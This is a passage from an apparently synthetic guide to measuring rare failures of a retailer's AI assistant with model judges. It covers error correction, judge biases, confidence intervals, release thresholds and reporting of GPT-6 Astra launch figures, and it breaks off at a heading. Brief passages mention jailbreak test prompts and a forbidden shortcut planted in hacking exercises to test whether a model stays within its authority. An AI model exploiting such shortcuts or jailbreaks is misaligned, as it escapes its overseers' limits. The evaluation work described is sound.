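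Published agreement figures can also mislead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human preferences and found that "85% agreement" on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But correcting for that much chance agreement would still leave a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie.

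### When experts disagree

Discussion can settle many disputes. Suppose the two experts discuss the 20 replies that only one of them flagged. In 17 cases, one of them had misread the reply or the guideline was unclear, and they now agree that eight of these replies are violations and nine are clean. They still disagree about the other three. For example, one expert finds "As I have already explained" condescending, while the other finds it merely firm.

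More discussion of those three would probably only show which expert is more persistent. Instead, the head of customer service can decide which reading the retailer wants and add it to the guideline, or the team can report the rate under both readings, here 1.3% and 1.6%. In either case, the team keeps the original votes, as it does when annotators disagree about toxicity.

The team shouldn't expect the judge to agree with experts better than they agree with each other. It can compare the judge with each expert separately and check whether they agree about as well as the experts do with each other. For HalluHard, the judge fell short of that standard on whether sources supported claims. A judge that meets the standard may still miss violations that both experts catch, so the team also measures the share of these violations that the judge catches.

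Mistakes in the human labels also distort the judge's measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity measured against fallible labels describes agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. The effect is large for rare faults. Suppose 128 of 10,000 replies are violations, and annotators flag all of them but also mistakenly flag 99 clean replies, or 1%. A perfect judge would then seem to catch only 128 of 227 violations, or 56%. A second person should therefore check every reply that the first labels a violation. If the team knows how often its annotators err, it can calculate a correction, provided their errors are unrelated to the judge's.

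### From the flagged rate to the true rate

A judge's flags include true violations that it caught and clean replies that it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

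Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If a judge flags 3% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%.

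| Per 10,000 replies | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks down to the customer | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Clean | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 103 of the 300 flags, about a third, are correct. The judge wrongly flags 2% of clean replies, but clean replies are so common that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

A judge like this can't test the retailer's 0.1% limit on insults on its own. It would flag about 200 of 10,000 replies if the assistant never insulted anyone, and about 208 if the assistant insulted people at exactly the limit. Random variation between samples can easily change the count by 25 or more, so the count can't show which is the case.

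The team also cannot simply subtract the expected false flags, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate by about 0.13 points, which is more than the limit. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 75,000 labelled clean replies.

If staff review every flag, as in the retailer's original criterion, the team can divide the number of confirmed insults by the judge's sensitivity to account for those the judge missed. If staff confirm eight insults and the sensitivity is 0.80, the estimate is ten, or 0.1%.

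### How certain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × P(1 − P)/c + R² × S(1 − S)/v] ÷ (S + P − 1)²

F is the flagged rate in n replies, R is the corrected rate, S is the sensitivity measured on v violations, and P is the specificity measured on c clean replies. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The full method also adjusts slightly for small samples, but this hardly matters here.

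| What the team knows about the judge | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Exact sensitivity and specificity | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| 500 clean labels and 100 violations | 0% to 2.9% |
| 500 clean labels and 1,000 violations | 0% to 2.9% |
| 5,000 clean labels and 100 violations | 0.6% to 1.9% |

Labelling more violations makes almost no difference to this interval, because violations are so rare that errors in specificity have a much larger effect. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the retailer would label about ten clean replies for each violation. Labelled violations matter more if staff review every flag, because the calculation then no longer uses specificity.

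With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. On a film dataset, the audit had only three labels for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

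The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weak judge magnifies any error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 could judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The divisor ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies an error by about seven.

### Prediction-powered inference

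Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's rate on a large set of replies and corrects it by the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

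Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of 10,000 replies. Staff label another 1,000 from the same traffic and find violations in 1.5%, while the judge flags 3.4% of them. The judge's rate on this sample is 1.9 points too high, so the estimated violation rate for the traffic is 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1%. This is lower than the staff's 1.5% because the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of the 10,000 replies, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more violations than usual.

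The basic formula relies too heavily on a judge whose flags are mostly wrong. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the basic formula. Chen and colleagues derive the weight that gives the narrowest interval. For the retailer's judge, that weight is about 0.3, so the estimate is 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.4, or about 1.4%.

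The table compares the methods when the true rate is 1.3%, staff have labelled 1,000 randomly chosen replies, and only the judge has graded another 10,000.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.7 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±1.2 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.6 points |

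Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The third, the tuned version, helps only about as much as 300 extra human labels would. Arawjo suggests using a judge in this way only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and for the retailer's judge it is about 0.26. The judge may still be useful for finding violations to fix.

The corrections rank similarly on real data. In Chen and colleagues' tests on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the tuned method's intervals were about three times narrower than those from the sensitivity and specificity correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on preferences from the same website, and no judge's corrected estimate was more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini's corrected estimate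 was more precise than the one from human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample with the same violation rate as the replies the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the violation rates differ, whereas the correction for sensitivity and specificity stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The retailer would need to weight its sample of 300 flagged and 700 passed replies before using it for prediction-powered inference. A team that uses the results so far to choose which replies to label next needs one of the adaptive versions listed in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

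Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but if 1.3% of replies contain violations, a random sample of 15 has about an 82% chance of containing none.

An automatic grader's scores still need correcting when the grader agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons on rating scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to show a false difference when agreement between the grader and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced this risk but did not remove it.

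### Biases of model judges

Sensitivity and specificity are averages, so they can hide errors that depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the two answers shown to seven language-model judges and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they repeated the question without swapping. The swap changed at most six verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, but 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges.

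The order of the answers still sways some recent models. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge departed from choosing the first answer half the time, and found gaps from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated the test. A team that compares two versions of a reply should ask the judge in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Order doesn't matter when the judge grades one reply at a time, which is how it grades most of the retailer's criteria.

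The older warning that judges favour long answers no longer holds for every judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 judges turned against it often enough to count as biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The retailer can test its own judge by adding a sentence that adds nothing to some replies and deleting a necessary one from others, then checking that only the deletions worsen the verdict on completeness.

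Judges may also favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on tasks where code could determine the right verdict. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the output was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to ten points, though this was measured against a vote among five model judges, not human labels.

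At least part of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may be poor judgement rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a question is likely both to answer it wrongly and to miss the error when grading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often preferred that one too, and its uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgements, so that high scores for good answers don't count as bias.

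The retailer should choose a judge from a different model family than its assistant, because either cause would lead a judge from the same family to pass the assistant's mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that it does, but Roytburg and colleagues found little support for this, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on one of their benchmarks.

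Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, but the order of the answers biased all eight typed models. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes that bias. Bias from tone is harder to fix. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were also sensitive to tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop. A shop that wants warm replies should still check that warmth doesn't affect its judge's verdicts on accuracy.

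### Fixing the version and repeating the check

The measured sensitivity and specificity apply only to the version of the judge that the team tested. Norman and colleagues warn that hosted judges can change without notice, as Perspective did. Jackson and colleagues set a good example for reporting by naming their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview (09-2025) with reasoning, and explaining that they chose it over three others because it agreed best with manual grading. The retailer should also save the labelling guideline and the labelled replies. Commey recommends keeping test cases under version control with the prompts they test, which lets the team see later which versions belonged together.

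The team can regrade its control set when the judge or its prompt changes. That set is not enough when the assistant changes, because the new assistant may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for two models could make the more accurate model appear worse.

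The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose a new assistant talks down to 2% of customers instead of 1.3%, but more subtly, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.40. The judge flags about 2.8% of replies, and the correction based on the old sensitivity gives an estimated true rate of 1.0%. The team would report an improvement when the assistant had become worse. To avoid this, staff need to label a fresh sample of the new assistant's replies, including some that the judge passed, before the team compares the two versions.

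## Setting thresholds, sampling outputs and reporting results

Even a perfect judge's results cover only the replies it grades. The team still has to decide which questions to ask the assistant, how many replies to grade, and what failure rate should stop a release.

### Choosing which prompts to sample

A team can draw its prompts from ordinary traffic, from rare subjects where a mistake would be serious, or from people and programs that try to provoke failures. Only ordinary traffic shows how often customers encounter failures. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra's safe completion rates, which come from challenging prompts, don't measure this.

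Hard prompts can also exaggerate progress. One of OpenAI's tests uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) written by models that were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models are therefore expected to score low.

The retailer could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose it collects 200 questions to which the assistant has given a wrong deadline, and each produces a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the team asks them all again, the unchanged assistant will get about 140 right and 60 wrong. If a new version also gets 60 wrong, comparing that with the original 200 would suggest a large improvement where there was none. Running both versions afresh avoids this mistake, but the questions would still favour the new version because the team chose them for the old version's weaknesses.

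Results on rare subjects can be included in the overall rate if the team knows how common those subjects are. Questions about recalled products might make up 0.2% of traffic, so 10,000 random questions would include only about 20. The team draws another 500 at random from the past year's questions on that subject and finds dangerous answers to 15, or 3%. Such answers then affect 0.2% × 3% = 0.006% of all conversations, or three a month out of 50,000. Invented and adversarial prompts have no known share of traffic, so the team can't do this calculation for them.

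Real traffic can also come from people who differ from the intended users. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. A retailer that tests its assistant on questions from its own staff has the same limitation. Customer questions from the previous month are a better test, but a retailer that runs the test in November will miss questions about Christmas returns.

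The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators of customer-facing products to write prompts that resemble real ones in format, style and complexity (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). For the retailer, that means testing with whole conversations, including typing errors.

### What a limit of 0.1% requires

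If staff confirm ten insults in 10,000 random replies, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if the team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of replies. It works badly when p is near zero. If no replies fail, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it for samples of fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

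A large sample doesn't solve the problem when failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues' formula for when the interval extends below zero implies that this happens with three or fewer failures, even in 10,000 replies. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For ten insults in 10,000 replies, this gives 0.05% to 0.18%, while the textbook formula gives 0.04% to 0.16%.

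The retailer's original rule allows a release up to nine confirmed insults. But nine insults don't show that the true rate is below 0.1%, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce nine or fewer almost half the time. At the 95% level, only four or fewer insults would support that claim, because an assistant at 0.1% would produce four or fewer about 3% of the time, but five or fewer about 7% of the time.

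| True rate of insults | Chance of passing if the rule allows nine | Chance of passing if the rule allows four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.05% | 97% | 44% |
| 0.10% | 46% | 3% |
| 0.15% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.20% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |

The stricter rule protects customers but blocks more than half of the releases whose true rate is only 0.05%. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. With 40,000 replies, the team could allow 29 insults at the same level of confidence, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 98% of the time. The extra grading costs little, but a judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean replies would give staff another 600 to read.

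These counts assume that the team finds every insult. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the maximum number of staff-confirmed insults allowed in 10,000 replies drops from four to three.

### When the team finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983.

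A sample of 3,000 replies with no insults therefore supports a rate below 0.1%, while the 100 conversations from the retailer's error analysis could only support a rate below 3%. Stricter limits require much larger samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

Each failure raises the number of replies needed to support a limit of 0.1%.

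| Failures found | Replies needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 9,200 | 0.04% |
| 9 | 15,700 | 0.06% |
| 29 | 39,500 | 0.07% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems that learn by trial and error, suggests starting with a small sample and extending it only while a pass remains feasible. This saves work, but every extension gives a bad release another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the team checks 3,000 replies, finds one insult and extends the sample to 4,700. Allowing this extension raises the chance that an assistant exactly at the limit passes from 5% to about 7.6%. The team should either plan its extensions in advance and use stricter counts, or use an interval that stays valid however often the team checks the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such an interval, which requires a somewhat larger sample.

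The 3 ÷ n rule covers only situations like those in the sample. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. The company says this doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world.

Researchers are also looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer labelled outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that uses the changes safety training made to a model's word probabilities to make failures more common, measures the increased failure rate, and estimates the original rate from it. The method needs up to about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. That is accurate enough to distinguish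 one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to show whether a rate is just above or just below 0.1%. A retailer that rents a model through an online service is also unlikely to have the access the method needs.

### Several replies to the same question

The formulas so far treat every reply as independent, but replies to the same question or from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Ten insults in one long conversation are therefore weaker evidence of the overall rate than ten insults to different customers.

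Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to allow for this. The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true rate by chance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The clustered version takes four steps:

1. For each question, subtract the expected number of failures (replies to that question × overall failure rate) from the actual number.
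2. Square each result.
3. Add up the squares and take the square root.
4. Divide by the total number of replies.

In the retailer's difficult set, 400 questions with five replies each produced 18 insults, spread over 12 questions. If eight questions drew one insult each, three drew two and one drew four, the ordinary standard error is 0.21 percentage points and the standard error clustered by question is 0.30. Clustering widens the 95% interval around the 0.9% rate from 0.5–1.3% to 0.3–1.5%. The 2,000 replies contain about as much information as 1,000 replies to separate questions.

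Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered confidence intervals are unreliable in small samples, so a result that depends on 12 questions is only a rough guide.

The retailer avoids the problem in its main sample by taking one reply per conversation. Repeated answers make a result more precise, but adding the same number of new questions helps more. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly across questions, a second answer to each question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. They make sense for the difficult set because good difficult questions take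 time to write.

Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. A model that answers a question with an insult one time in ten at the temperature customers get might never do so at a temperature of zero, so the test should use the customers' settings.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

When the retailer changes its assistant, it should ask both versions the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty from the result. If the old version makes an unsupported claim in 50 of 1,000 replies and the new version in 70, the measured rate has risen from 5% to 7%.

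| | New version: supported | New version: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: supported | 920 | 30 |
| Old version: unsupported | 10 | 40 |

The two versions differ on only 40 questions. The rate has risen by (30 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(30 + 10 − 20² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.63 points

so the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The new version is very probably worse. Had the team used a separate set of 1,000 questions for each version and found the same two rates, the interval would have run from −0.1 to 4.1 points, and the team couldn't have ruled out chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

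The right interval also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the retailer only wants to know which version does better on its own 400 difficult questions, it needs to allow only for variation between runs. A claim about difficult questions in general needs a wider interval because it must also allow for the choice of questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for the wider population.

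Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If the team tests all 12 style rules at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 46% chance of at least one "significant" difference, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 is a simple, cautious remedy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examined a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

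A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor at handling hateful requests that combine text and images, but that the decline "is not statistically significant". Readers can't tell from this how large a decline the test could have missed. The retailer can instead decide in advance how much worse a result it would tolerate, say half a point, and approve the new version only if the whole interval for the decline lies below that limit.

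### Where a release threshold comes from

Teams can base a release threshold on how much harm a failure would cause, how well staff or the existing system perform, what a law or contract requires, or what current models can achieve.

**Costs.** In the retailer's check of 1,000 replies, 846 gave a supported answer, 66 made an unsupported claim (with or without a hedge), and 88 abstained. The earlier example put the saving from a correct reply at $3 and the cost of a wrong one at $27, both compared with passing the question to staff. If the assistant also costs $1 per question to run, and every unsupported claim is wrong, the result per 1,000 questions is

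846 × $3 − 66 × $27 − 1,000 × $1 = −$244

With the same number of correct answers, the retailer breaks even at about 57 wrong replies, a limit of 5.7%. The assistant exceeds that limit, but if it declined to answer the 100 questions that the help pages don't cover, wrong replies would fall to 36 and the retailer would gain $566.

This calculation includes only the retailer's costs. If a wrong reply also costs the customer $20 on average and the retailer includes that cost, the limit falls to 3.3%, so 36 wrong replies in 1,000 are too many.

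Insults need a separate limit. Suppose each one costs $200 in apologies and lost business, with a 1% chance of a public controversy that costs $80,000. The expected cost per insult is $200 + 0.01 × $80,000 = $1,000. At the current limit of 0.1%, the retailer would see 50 insults in its 50,000 monthly conversations and lose $50,000, more than the roughly $28,000 that the improved assistant gains. If the retailer will accept a loss of $5,000 a month, the limit is five insults, or 0.01%. As evidence that the assistant meets this limit, the team would need a sample of 30,000 replies with no insults.

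The guess about what a public controversy costs affects the limit most. If one costs $8,000 instead of $80,000, the same budget allows a limit of about 0.036%. The team should publish such guesses next to the limit so that others can challenge them.

The team can base a threshold on present performance by having reviewers grade 1,000 staff replies to similar questions without knowing who wrote them. If 20 contain a wrong term, the rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. "No worse than our staff" is therefore an inexact limit, and the International Network advises that baselines should also be statistically robust. A target can also be set against an existing system. Anthropic gives the example of a sentiment classifier that must reach an F1 score of at least 0.85, described as a 5% improvement on the current baseline. Either kind of baseline can be too lenient. An assistant may repeat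 the same error to everybody who asks, whereas one employee's misunderstanding affects only that person's customers.

A contract or law can set the threshold. A manufacturer's contract might allow no more than 1% of replies to misstate its warranty. A law may prohibit something outright, such as denying a refund the customer is owed. Sampling can't prove that the rate is zero, so the team needs another safeguard for these cases, such as a code check that sends every refusal of a refund to staff.

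Anthropic advises developers to base targets on benchmarks, earlier experiments, research or expert knowledge, and not to demand more than current models can do. This is reasonable for a quality the team hopes to improve, such as brevity, but not for insults, which offend customers just as much if every available model produces them. If no model can meet a limit on serious harm, the retailer can narrow the questions the assistant answers, have staff approve its replies, or not launch it.

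The team should write down the limit, whatever its source, and decide how strong the evidence has to be before it sees the results. An observed rate below the limit may be enough for replies over 120 words, but for insults the upper end of the interval around the observed rate should be below the limit.

### The revised figures for GPT-6 Astra

A rate is hard to interpret when its details are missing, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the results on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark changed twice in just over a day.

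| Copy of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. This explanation covered the whole post, not the hallucination rate in particular.

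A few points of noise matter little for a score of 60%, but they are as large as a rate of 4.2%. Astra stayed well ahead of Sol throughout, though the size of its lead varied, with Sol's rate about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the second.

The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy criticised OpenAI for leaving out the number of test items, which would help readers judge the explanation. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would mean 21 errors and an interval from 2.8% to 6.3%, so chance could account for much of the change. With 10,000 items, the interval would run from 3.8% to 4.6%, and a fall to 2% would almost certainly mean that something in the test had changed. Both models' rates fell together, which also suggests, but does not confirm, a shared change in the set-up.

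Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get better scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that OpenAI's revisions mostly favoured Astra. The hallucination figures are weak evidence of this, since Sol's rate also improved and OpenAI soon restored the less flattering numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but called for a norm of companies explaining what changed.

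Reporting the best of several runs can make a model look better than it is, even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI states that its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. Suppose a model's true error rate is 4.2% at each of five settings, and a company tests 500 items at each. On average, the lowest of the five measured rates would be about 3.2%. The retailer should report the result for the setting it will use, or retest the best setting on new questions.

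The software around a model can matter even more. TNW reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. TNW had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard software. The retailer would learn little about its assistant by testing the model alone, because the assistant also depends on a search tool, instructions and filters.

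OpenAI handled a later correction better, giving the date and reason, though not the old values. According to the change log in Astra's system card, the company revised the model's results on the medical benchmark HealthBench on 22 September because of a misconfiguration.

### What a reported rate must state

Official guidance on reporting is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft that has analysing and reporting results as one of its three parts. The problems in this section and earlier ones suggest a minimum of eight items:

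1. **The definition and counting rule.** What counts as a failure, and what does the team divide by?
2. **The source of the prompts.** Did they come from ordinary traffic, and from which dates? If not, the report should say that the rate doesn't estimate how often users meet the failure.
3. **The counts.** How many failures, replies, questions and conversations are there?
4. **The uncertainty.** What is the interval, how did the team calculate it, and does it apply to these questions alone or to similar ones too?
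5. **The product.** Which model version, instructions, search software, filters and settings did the team test?
6. **The grader.** Which version did the team use, how often is it wrong, and does the rate allow for its errors?
7. **The release threshold.** What is the limit, where did it come from, and when did the team set it?
8. **Any revisions.** What were the old and new figures, when did they change, and why? The International Network similarly asks evaluators to document each change to a test and its effect on the results.

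A report of a comparison should also give the size of the difference, its interval and the type of test. Chandrahas's software puts these into one sentence. For the retailer's two versions, the sentence might read: "The new version makes unsupported claims more often, by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.2, paired comparison, 1,000 questions)."

The retailer's report on insults could fit in a paragraph:

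> We asked version 14 of the assistant 10,000 questions, drawn at random from October's log, using its live settings and a separate conversation for each question. Our model judge, which catches about 80% of insults as defined in version 3 of our policy, flagged 204 replies, and two members of staff confirmed that four of these contained insults. Allowing for those the judge missed, we estimate that 0.05% of replies contain an insult (95% interval 0.02% to 0.13%, treating the judge's 80% as exact). The interval extends above the 0.1% limit we set in September, based on the cost of complaints, so this sample does not show that the assistant meets the limit.

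## Testing whether a metric tracks what matters

A report can state its sample, grader and interval correctly and still measure the wrong quality. If the retailer's judge mainly detects swear words, "0.05% of replies contain an insult" means that 0.05% contain an insult with a swear word in it. The team needs evidence of validity to discover such a mistake.

### Five kinds of validity evidence

| Evidence | Question | A test the retailer can run |
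|---|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | Does the test include every part of the construct? | Split the definition of an insult into parts, such as calling someone dishonest, and count the test questions that could provoke each |
| Agreement (convergent validity) | Do other measures of the same quality give similar results? | Grade 500 replies with the judge, a guard model and staff, and compare the flags |
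| Independence (discriminant validity) | Does the score ignore what it should not measure? | Among replies that staff passed, compare the judge's flags by length, dialect and topic |
| Prediction (predictive validity) | Do the scores go with later events? | Check whether customers who received flagged replies complain more often |
| Consequences (consequential validity) | What happens when people act on the number? | Three months after a decision based on the metric, look for customers who now get worse service |

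Hallucination detectors that mostly flag hedged answers fail the independence test. The test for consequences can reveal harm even when the metric is accurate. Suppose the retailer lowers its hallucination rate by passing difficult questions to staff, who work from nine to five. Customers who send those questions at night now wait until morning, a delay the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

Most researchers offer only one kind of evidence that their measurements are valid. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. The researchers gave some evidence of validity for 42 of the tasks, but for 28 of those they gave only one kind, most often agreement with another measure.

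Agreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret on its own, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to answer format, and grouped the rest by the concept each was meant to measure. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be faulty, or they may define the concept in different but reasonable ways.

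Benchmarks can also agree for the wrong reason. Those with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and a shared format predicted this similarity better than a shared concept did. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

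A developer of a new benchmark can run a simple version of this check by scoring some of the same models and comparing the results with Desai and colleagues' published data. The retailer has only one assistant, so it would compare measures across that assistant's replies instead. It should first write down which measures it expects to correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) also recommends stating expectations first. For example, insult flags should correlate with complaints about rudeness but not with word count.

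### A review of 445 benchmarks

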